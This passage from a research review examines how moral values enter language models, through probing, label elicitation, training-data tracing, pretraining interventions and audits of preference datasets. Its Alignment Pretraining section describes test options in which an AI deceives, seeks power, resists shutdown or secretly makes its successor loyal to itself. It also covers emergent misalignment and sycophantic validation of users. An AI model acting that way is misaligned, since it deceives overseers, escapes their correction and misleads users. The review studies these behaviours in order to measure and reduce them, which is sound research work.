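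*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applied a similar method in January 2026 to seven base models and the assistants made from them. The researchers looked for a separate direction for each of the five themes of moral foundations theory by averaging a model's internal numbers over about 200 short scenarios and subtracting the average for other scenarios. They then tested whether Reddit comments that annotators had marked for a theme scored higher along its direction than comparison comments.

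Comments marked for a theme scored higher on average than comparison comments in all 35 combinations of model and theme. The differences were modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, although the paper calls the themes highly separable. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a marked comment would outscore a comparison comment 55% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures also come from whichever layer of the model (one of its successive processing steps) separated the comments best, which somewhat inflates them.

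Later training changed the strength of these directions in ways that depended on the developer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five themes became less distinct. The researchers describe this as rewiring a structure that pretraining had already produced. Two assistants could therefore differ in moral emphasis even if their base models learned from much the same web text.

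The directions also affect how a model answers a moral questionnaire. When the researchers added a multiple of a theme's direction to a model's internal numbers as it answered, its endorsement of that theme rose roughly in proportion. Subtracting the direction lowered it. This worked in 68 of 70 combinations of model and theme, but the text that produced the directions remains unknown.

A direction found by contrasting good acts with bad ones may capture more than morality. *Value Entanglement* used descriptions of 17 acts, each written in four versions with progressively more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar were unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence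 about paying for clean water projects.

Qwen's moral ratings matched people's closely (0.97) and barely responded to grammar, but morality did influence its judgments of grammar and price. When the researchers reversed the moral direction inside the model, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Steering a model along a "moral" direction can therefore change judgments that have nothing to do with morality. Base models showed the same overlap between morality, grammar and price in their internal numbers as the assistants did, so later training cannot be its only source.

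A more basic limit of probing as a measure of character is that a model can represent authority accurately without deferring to it, much as a historian can understand feudal loyalty without feeling it. Moral directions are evidence of what a model has learned about morality, but only weak evidence of how it will act.

### Drawing moral labels from a base model

Another way to study a base model is to see whether it can label moral cases without being given any correct answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did this with an existing algorithm, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM). The algorithm looks for the set of labels that the model finds most coherent as a whole. Its score for a set of labels is

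score = Σ log P(label of a case | the case and all the other labelled cases) − a penalty for contradictions

The first part is high when each label is easy to predict from the others. The search works as follows.

1. The algorithm gives random labels to a few cases, such as True or False for "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."
2. It picks another case, or one it has already labelled, and proposes a label.
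3. It corrects contradictions, such as ranking A above B and also B above A.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a poor solution.

Suppose three labels fit together so well that the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The first part of the score is 3 × log 0.9 = −0.32. If reversing one label lowers its probability to 0.2 and those of the other two to 0.8, this part of the score falls to −2.06. The algorithm would usually reject that change.

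On a sample of 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the crowd workers' at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. Asked directly, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance. The next table shows selected results for ETHICS, with 1,024 items from each of four parts. (The study left out the part on virtue.)

| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Asked directly | With ICM |
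|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. Their results do show that base models contain much more moral information than appears in their direct answers, but some of the gain from ICM may have little to do with morality. Base models often don't answer the question they are given, and ICM surrounds each case with labelled examples that show what kind of answer is expected. The researchers gave many worked examples to the chat models but not to the base models, so the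 results cannot separate the effect of seeing examples from the effect of searching for coherent labels.

Memorisation is another possibility. Both datasets were public years before these models, and half of the commonsense part of ETHICS comes from Reddit, so the official labels may have been in the training data even though ICM needs none from the researcher. If a model has memorised some of them, they will also score as coherent.

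ICM is also a test of knowledge. It finds the labels that are coherent according to a model, and the researchers compare them with crowd workers' labels. A base model that scores 96% has evidently learned what people call wrong, but that knowledge could also help it write a convincing villain.

### Searching the training data

Outside researchers can search for the source of an answer only if the developer has released the training data. OLMo-2-32B is one of the few capable models whose training data is public. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked it moral questions in six languages and traced its answers with OLMoTrace. This tool finds stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents containing them by how many distinctive words they share with the response.

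For 26,382 English answers, more than 90% of the matching documents came from DCLM, a huge collection of ordinary web pages. The rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia and the data used for later training. Pretraining data supplied 96.4% of the matches. A collection that makes up most of the training text will also supply most of the matches, so these figures don't show that web pages had an especially strong influence on the model's morality. Some of the smaller academic and instructional collections contained documents at least as relevant to the answers as the web pages.

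The sources varied by language. DCLM supplied 72–78% of the matches for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish answers to one set of dilemmas, about 51% for Chinese answers and 18% for Russian ones. Many of the Chinese matches came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code. Code is an unlikely source of moral views, so some of these matches are probably stock phrases. When the researchers could identify a match's web address, the source was usually in the same language as the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish).

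Only about 3% of the words and word fragments in the English answers were part of passages copied from the retrieved text. This share was about the same for correct and incorrect answers, and the copied passages appeared mostly in the reasoning rather than the final decision. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model abstracts from many sources rather than reproducing particular ones.

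That reading is more likely for the explanations, but it is less certain for the verdicts. A model can memorise a judgment and express it in new words, which a search for exact matches would miss. A verdict on AITA can be just three letters long, so a model that had memorised every NTA and YTA on the forum could still produce text that has almost no overlap with the threads.

Farid and colleagues caution that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment. Suppose a model tells a narrator that "you are not responsible for other people's feelings". Thousands of pages may contain that sentence, and the model might have given the same advice without any one of them. Its tendency to excuse narrators may also come from pages that share no phrase with the answer, such as self-help articles that make the same point in other words. To show that a document mattered, a researcher would have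 to train the model without it and find that the answer changed.

### Changing the training text

Removing one document at a time and retraining the model would take far too much computation, so researchers add or remove whole categories of text. *The Moral Choice Machine*, an early example, retrained a sentence-scoring program on religious texts, constitutions, news from different years and books from different centuries. That program could only rate phrases, but experiments in 2026 have tested models that were also trained as assistants.

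*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how web text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One version used ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents about AI, such as stories about evil computers, with other web text. The remaining two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

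Each of the test's 4,174 questions had two options, one of them *misaligned*. In the misaligned option, the AI would deceive people, seek power, avoid being shut down or otherwise act against its developers' intentions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The first group of questions came from articles and the second from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group but not the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

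| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. This 25-point difference is strong evidence that pretraining text can affect a finished assistant. Adding the good examples also lowered average performance on general tests by 2–4 points.

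The evidence about the existing web is weaker. Removing text about AI lowered the base model's misaligned choices by 14–18 points, but the filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with the frightening stories, so it is unclear which mattered. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is close to indifference. Even the version trained on extra stories of bad AI showed almost no overall preference for bad behaviour. Each version was also trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

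In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added moral commentary to ordinary documents. They selected about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection, with half of the selected text harmful and half harmless. Another model then wrote a short first-person reflection on each document, based on a written list of principles. They wanted the model being trained to learn what the world is like from the documents and what an assistant should value from the reflections.

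After identical post-training, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option in unfamiliar dilemmas about 18 points less often than the plain model. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that researchers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The model trained on reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the plain model ranked learning and creativity highest. In a smaller model trained on less text, the improvement on the dilemmas was only about 2 points.

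This gain also depended on fine-tuning, and appeared only when the example replies were in the same voice as the reflections. With ordinary example replies, the values from pretraining hardly affected how the model answered the dilemmas. The reflections had made the model able to take on a certain character, but fine-tuning had to teach the assistant to do so.

The two experiments gave different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents at the very end of pretraining (15.2% misaligned choices in the finished assistant, compared with 13.2% when they added documents throughout). Minder and colleagues found no benefit on the dilemmas when they added the reflections only at the end, possibly because the reflections only commented on other people's text, while the documents in the first experiment showed an AI making the kind of choice being tested.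 A model may pick up a demonstrated choice quickly but need longer to form values that carry over to new situations.

### How later training can undo the effect

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested whether values from late pretraining survive when later examples conflict with them. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, so that the models' earlier training data would not influence the result. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of egalitarian rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

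When the charter and profit later favored different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet its answers in conversation were as accurate about the charter as before and about as likely to express a preference for rules over profit, so the change would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

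Rules that appeared only in the documents also had a limited effect. The fine-tuning data contained no examples for two of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about these two rules raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the rules without showing an AI following them.

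These results are compatible with the more hopeful ones, because later training mostly left the new values alone or reinforced them in the experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues, whereas Baines and colleagues deliberately contradicted them. Pretraining text seems to determine how a model behaves where later examples give no guidance, but even a few clear examples to the contrary can override it. Pretraining text can also influence the reward models used in later training, in which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found persistent value biases.

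Such experiments also need careful controls. Any extra training can change a model, so *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), which trains models on documents about the welfare of people, other living things and AI, includes a comparison model trained on the same amount of neutral text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares teaching compassion through documents with teaching it through question-and-answer pairs with similar content. But the document model was trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model on only 0.19 million, so a difference between them could reflect the quantity of data as well as its format.

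None of these experiments tested everyday quarrels. To find out whether models judge narrators the way they do because of AITA, a researcher could train one model on an open training collection and another on the same collection without the forum and similar advice pages. Both models would then need the same later training and the same test on new posts. Until someone does this, any claim that a model learned its leniency or strictness from Reddit is a guess.

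### Whose morality the models absorb

Most web text in these collections is in English, and much of it comes from a few rich countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) notes that Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to stress autonomy and individual rights. Many other societies place more weight on communal obligations, duty and spiritual purity. A model trained mainly on text from WEIRD societies might treat their priorities as universal.

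*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares models' estimates of the moral values of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models overestimated how much people care about moral matters in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and asking in local languages did not remove the pattern.

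The study tests how well models estimate other people's values, which doesn't show what the models themselves value. A model could underestimate how much Moroccans care about purity and still give a Moroccan user good advice, or estimate it correctly and ignore it. The main models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are also old now. The study doesn't show that web text is the cause, either. Dolan quotes Mohammad Atari, a co-author, as attributing the pattern both to the data and to how companies make chatbots "appropriate", which often relies on Western reviewers.

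Farid and colleagues come closer to testing the models' own judgments. They gave 13 open models dilemmas that people in six language communities had judged themselves, and compared the models' answers with each community's majority. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of this gap may reflect poorer command of Arabic and Hindi rather than a different morality. But the best model's explanations relied mostly on consequences in five of the languages, and on duty only in Hindi.

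Training text in a local language does not guarantee local values either. OLMo's Hindi answers mostly matched Hindi pages from South Asia, and its Russian answers mostly matched Russian pages. But across the models, a community's self-reported values poorly predicted the choices the models made in its language.

In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the models' explanations stressed autonomy far more than the comments on AITA, whose users are mostly American. American values absorbed from American text therefore don't fully explain this emphasis. Some other part of the web, or later training, must have added to it.

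Web text also contains attitudes towards particular groups. Alizadeh and colleagues had models judge 8,094 statements that people of various groups have certain human rights, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Base models rejected 12% of them, chat models 10%, and ICM's labels 4%. But the models rejected far fewer statements when the wording was that people *should* have the right, so many of the rejections may be claims about how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them.

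### Good by default, or a cast of characters

The *alignment by default* argument holds that a model trained to predict human writing will end up close to human values without much special effort. People constantly praise, blame and excuse each other in writing, so a model has to learn what they approve of to predict what they will write next. Later training only has to direct the assistant towards an idea of good conduct that the model already has, which should take far fewer examples than teaching the idea from scratch.

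Moral directions and the results from ICM support the first part of this argument, that base models learn a good deal about what people call right and wrong. The step from having an idea of right and wrong to acting on it is the weak point, because the web also contains the words of liars, bullies and swindlers, and a model has to learn how they behave to predict what they will write.

Minder and colleagues start from this second view. They draw on the *persona selection model*, proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2026, in which a base model learns to imitate many characters and post-training assembles the assistant from them. The assistant's values then depend on which characters it is assembled from. Text about AI may matter especially, because an assistant that has learned it is an AI may behave like the AIs in the stories it was trained on. Tice and colleagues call this *self-fulfilling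 misalignment* when the stories are about AIs that deceive or harm people.

Their results only partly support this. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model trained with these stories behaved better than the ordinary version. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. If so, whether the training text contains such stories matters less than whether later training can steer the model away from the behaviour they describe.

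Other evidence suggests that models can still behave like the villains in their training text. Training an otherwise well-behaved model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as unsafe computer code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Tice and colleagues found that their stories of well-behaved AI did not protect a model against this effect.

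Alignment by default is therefore a plausible claim about what models know but a doubtful one about how they act. The ordinary model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of human writing and then went through standard post-training. It still chose the misaligned option a third of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model was small, and its safety training dealt mainly with misuse by users, so a current assistant might do much better, but much of that improvement would come from the further training.

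AITA threads include narrators who make excuses, commenters who scold them and a few who sympathise. When the forum blamed the narrator, GPT-4o usually offered reassurance, which the top-voted comments rarely did. A model that simply imitated those comments would rarely reassure the narrator, so GPT-4o's reassurance must have come from other text, later training or both.

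## Auditing preference data with the same measures

If GPT-4o did not learn its reassuring manner from the top comments on AITA, it may have learned it from preference data. Researchers can check preference data for such a tendency before training a model on it, by comparing the replies people chose with the ones they rejected.

### How preference data differs from forum judgments

A record in a preference dataset usually contains a prompt, two replies written by models, and one person's choice between them. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is a widely used example. Some crowd workers asked a model for help or advice and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke it into saying something harmful. *COPR* (2023) reports that this second group picked the more harmful reply, but *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that they picked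 the more harmless one. The finished dataset is supposed to mark the safer reply as preferred, and anyone who reuses it should check a sample to make sure.

Some raters are unpaid. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer.

| | AITA thread | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Readers who choose to comment | Paid workers, or visitors to a site such as LMArena |
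| What they judge | A person's conduct | Two or more replies to a prompt |
| What they are asked | Who is at fault? | Which reply is better, more helpful or less harmful? |
| Their link to the case | Strangers to the conflict | Often the person who wrote the prompt |
| Incentives | Attention and upvotes | Pay, or a useful answer |
| Anonymity | Public username, background mostly unknown | No public name, but some datasets record age, country or politics |
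| Disagreement | Often dozens of verdicts on one case, which a researcher can keep | Often a single choice per pair, and training usually merges all choices into one score |

Whether raters are personally involved in the case may matter most for moral sycophancy. On AITA, the narrator doesn't decide the verdict, but in much preference data, the person who asked the question also rates the answers. People might reward a reply that takes their side even if they would blame a stranger for the same act.

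Disagreement is also harder to study when each pair has only one rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that merging everyone's choices into one score can systematically favour majority groups. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic problem that people often answer such questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

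Even when a dataset records only one choice per pair, an auditor can look for choices that conflict with those made on similar prompts. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) did this for HH-RLHF. It flagged the 5.3% of records whose choices were most unusual compared with those in similar records, and had a language model compare each one with the similar record that contradicted it most. The model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons. In some, a rater had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Even among randomly chosen records, the model judged about 15% to be at fault in a contradiction. That figure depends partly on which replies the model rates as good, but it suggests that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF learns from many conflicting choices.

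### What the conversations are about

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) asked which human values such datasets contain. They drew up a list of seven values from articles in nine journals, mostly in philosophy, and five researchers used it to label 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. When all five labelled the same 200 items, they agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% of them correct.

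Information seeking (37%) and wisdom or knowledge (31%) were the most common values in the hand-labelled items, while justice and rights accounted for only 3%. The table gives the classifier's results for these three values.

| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom or knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
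| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The chosen and rejected columns are almost identical because the classifier mostly detected what users had asked about, not what raters preferred. A request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a question about how to buy a slave counts as justice and rights, even though the user is hardly expressing that value. Both versions of an HH-RLHF record share the same conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the reply that differed.

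The other two datasets reveal even less about preferences. For WebGPT Comparisons, Obi and colleagues used the first of the two answers to each question, whether or not the rater had preferred it. For Alpaca GPT-4, each instruction they used had only one reply. Their results therefore indicate which subjects the datasets cover. This is still useful because a dataset with few conversations about justice gives a model few chances to learn how people want it to discuss justice.

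Reading the items by hand also revealed choices that the percentages don't show. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the reply marked as chosen suggested changing the definition of a woman.

### From choices to readable rules

Other audits start from the choice itself. In *constitutional AI*, a model judges replies by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by looking for the short list of principles that best reproduces choices people have already made.

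1. A language model reads each pair, along with the rater's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the rater's choice.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect matches.

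The researchers test the finished list of principles by having a model follow it on new pairs of replies and measuring how often the model agrees with the raters. They also reversed every choice in a set of human ratings, so that the worse reply counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time when it picked the reply it judged best, and 66% of the time when it followed principles extracted from those choices. The method can therefore recover preferences that conflict with the model's own.

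The principles brought no such gain on the original ratings, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices without them. A model given a list of principles can therefore reach high agreement with the raters even if the list doesn't contain their actual reasons. Its score is informative only when compared with that of a model without a list.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first identifies how the replies in a dataset differ, then tests which of those differences predict people's choices, rather than starting with guesses about their reasons. If both replies in every pair are equally candid, the dataset can't show whether people prefer candid replies.

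Their method converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracts one reply's list from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes complicated data with a few active features at a time, then reduces the result to 32 features, about four of which apply to any given pair. A language model names each feature after reading examples, and the researchers keep only names that also fit new examples. Finally, they estimate

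P(reply A is chosen) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ)

where *z* is how much more strongly reply A shows the feature, ℓ is how much longer A is, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. Length needs its own term because raters often favour longer replies whatever they contain.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some features related to values and advice, and the percentage-point change in a reply's chance of being chosen when it has each feature.

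| Dataset | Chosen more often | Chosen less often |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives no usable harmful or unethical advice (+14) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests (−14); expresses uncertainty or deflects (−14) |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion (+11); keeps a neutral tone (+9) | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics (−14); asserts definitive opinions (−8) |
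| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refuses the request (−31); leaves out sexual content (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions without ethical or social critique (+36); favours traditional, cautious choices (+17) | Emphasises sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit votes | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance (+10); gives a definitive answer (+8) | Gives a brief reply without substance (−12) |

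The preferences in HH-RLHF and LMArena conflict on harmful requests. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, voters nearly always chose a model that complied with a toxic or sexual request over one that declined. A developer who combines the two datasets is therefore training on contradictory preferences. Reversing the votes on just the 1,000 clearest cases made a small reward model far more likely to favour safe answers.

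*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compared one list of personality traits across three datasets, likewise found that LMArena votes do little to encourage replies that are less harmful or that raise ethical considerations. But it found that most traits were about equally favoured in all three datasets, whereas Movva and colleagues conclude that most preferences are specific to one dataset. Part of this disagreement comes from method, because Movva and colleagues learned features separately from each dataset, and such features are bound to look different. To allow for that, they also had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and some preferences still reversed. For instance, flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

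A feature's name can also suggest the wrong explanation. Raters in Community Alignment disfavoured responses that brought up sustainability, usually because it was irrelevant to the question. One person, for example, asked how to build a website and was told to consider its environmental impact before starting. Indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn from their choices to mark down any mention of the environment.

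These features also explain preferences better in some datasets than in others. Their improvement over guessing was 93% of a trained reward model's on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. They therefore leave most of the difference between chosen and rejected replies unexplained in HH-RLHF, the dataset most directly concerned with harm.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 from the other method. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe replies, but it did at least as well on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. Its principles tend to be broader, so an auditor has reason to run both methods.

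### Do raters reward validation?

Cheng and colleagues looked directly for flattery, which neither method was designed to find, by applying ELEPHANT's labels to preference data. For the first version of their paper, they had GPT-4o pick out 1,404 requests for personal advice: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and 99 from UltraFeedback. Where a dataset gave each reply a score, they compared the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. Preferred replies were more validating and more indirect than the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in accepting the user's framing, or in *indirect action*, that version's label for advice that only helps a person cope.

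The final version extends this to 1,445 requests and adds 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often Cheng and colleagues found each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Advice requests, preferred | Advice requests, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

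The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. Raters favor replies that validate the user, but they often choose the other reply. If the two replies to a prompt validate the user independently of each other, only the preferred reply would validate in 25% of the pairs of advice replies, and only the rejected one in 20%. Raters would then choose the validating reply in about 55% of the pairs where only one reply validates. This percentage would be somewhat higher if the two replies to a prompt tend to resemble each other.

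These figures don't measure how strongly training amplifies this slight lean, so they can't establish whether it could produce assistants that validate users 50 points more often than people do. The rejected replies were also quite validating. Models wrote both replies in each pair, so some of the tendency to validate existed before anyone rated the replies.

The two kinds of data also cover different situations. In one published example, the user hates winter and wants to know how to get through it. The preferred reply was the only one that began by saying it understood. Choosing it was reasonable, because no one was at fault and nothing needed correcting. The choice shows a preference for sympathy, but it isn't evidence of a preference for being excused.

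There are two reasons for caution. An AI system rather than people produced the scores in UltraFeedback, although UltraFeedback supplied only 7% of the requests in the first version. The framing rate of 18–19% is also far below the 88% that ELEPHANT reports for models' replies to other advice requests. This gap suggests that the framing label worked differently on the two sets, so its null result is the least reliable of the three.

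### When Reddit votes are the preference data

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) combines the two kinds of source. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments on Reddit questions in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. People wrote both comments in each pair, and the preferred comment is the one other users scored higher. This preference is meant to reflect helpfulness.

Early votes can distort Reddit scores, so small differences between them mean little. Movva and colleagues therefore limited the dataset's second version to pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. A reward model predicted these choices better than those in the other four datasets in their main analysis, partly because the filter removes pairs with similar scores.

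Reddit voters favour comments that are entertaining and confident, with definitive answers, slang, anecdotes and jokes. They also favour comments that take a critical stance and stress negative consequences, which raters in Community Alignment tend to reject. A developer who wanted an assistant that flatters users less might therefore try training on Reddit votes, but would risk also making it flippant and overconfident. Training on the votes may also achieve little. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that training on SHP brought no meaningful improvement over supervised fine-tuning after correcting for the length of replies.

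SHP shows that a forum can provide two kinds of judgment. An AITA commenter who writes "YTA" is judging the narrator's conduct, while readers who upvote the comment are judging the comment itself, and may like its verdict, its reasoning or its wit. Anyone who turned AITA threads into preference pairs would be training on the upvoters' judgments.

### Broader groups of raters

Two recent collections, PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (2025), try to represent more people and more values. Both asked raters to hold conversations guided by their values. PRISM gathered ratings from people in diverse demographic groups and encouraged them to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Community Alignment identifies each rater by a code and records their country, age, gender, education and politics. Some of its raters also explained their choices in writing.

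PRISM drew its replies from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that these replies differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the subject. Community Alignment asked a single model for four replies with "diverse values", and these differ more in what they recommend, such as a luxury trip or a cheap one. Community Alignment's replies therefore give raters more chance to express their values, but some are strained, like the one about the website.

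Because Community Alignment has many choices from the same people, Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each preference varies between raters. Raters disagreed most about format. They generally disliked paragraphs where a list would do, but an estimated 18% preferred them. This feature scored 0.42 on a measure of how much raters differ, and no other feature scored above 0.22. Some differences were related to values. Preferences about sustainability and about cultural or spiritual reflections varied with politics, and preferences for traditional choices that respect authority varied by country. The analysis covered only English conversations, so it probably understates such differences.

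Researchers know much more about the raters in these collections than about AITA's commenters, and can study their disagreements instead of averaging them away. But the raters still judge a model's replies to their own prompts, not people's conduct. Someone who complains to a model about their sister and then picks the better reply is in the same position as someone who posts their own dispute on AITA, however representative the raters are as a group.

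### A fair comparison

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) applied the same procedure to moral dilemmas and to chatbot replies. A language model proposed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into a few dimensions. One dimension for the dilemmas, for example, runs from public exposure to privacy. The dimensions captured about 14–17% of the variation among the options in the dilemmas, but only 6% among the chatbot replies. Because the procedure produces a separate list of dimensions for each kind of data, it can't show whether people weigh the same value differently in the two. That would require a single list, fixed in advance, and the same cases.

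A comparison of forum judgments with preference data could go as follows.

1. Choose AITA posts from the whole range of consensus, from even splits to near unanimity.
2. Write two replies to each post, one blaming the narrator and one not, with the same length, warmth and format. Otherwise raters may be choosing the bullet points. For some posts, write two replies with the same verdict and vary only the warmth.
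3. Recruit both forum users and paid raters. In each group, ask a random half who was at fault and the other half which reply is better.
4. Ask everyone for reasons, and have people label these with one rubric, without knowing which group or question they came from.
5. Use equal numbers of judges, and report how far two groups would differ by chance.

The third step separates the effect of who judges from the effect of what they judge. Suppose that 30% of forum users blame the narrators, but only 10% of paid raters choose the reply that blames them. If 30% of paid raters also blame the narrators when asked directly, they see the fault but prefer a reply that doesn't mention it. If only 10% do, they are more lenient than the forum. With 40 judges in each group, chance would produce an average gap of about 8 points on a single post, so the comparison needs many posts. Another group could choose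 a reply while imagining they are the narrator, to test whether people want more leniency for themselves.

None of the audits described here made this comparison. Cheng and colleagues applied the same labels to forum comments and preference pairs, but the prompts were different. Movva and colleagues measured the same features in Reddit votes and raters' choices, but the prompts again differed, and people wrote the Reddit replies, while models wrote most of the replies that raters compared. Neither group ran ELEPHANT's two-sided test on raters, which would show whether people who read one side's account of a quarrel prefer the reply that clears that side, whichever side it is.

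All of these audits also used public datasets. The companies behind the leading assistants generally keep their preference data private, so outsiders can't tell whether it rewards the same things.

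## Finding the training stage that sets the disposition

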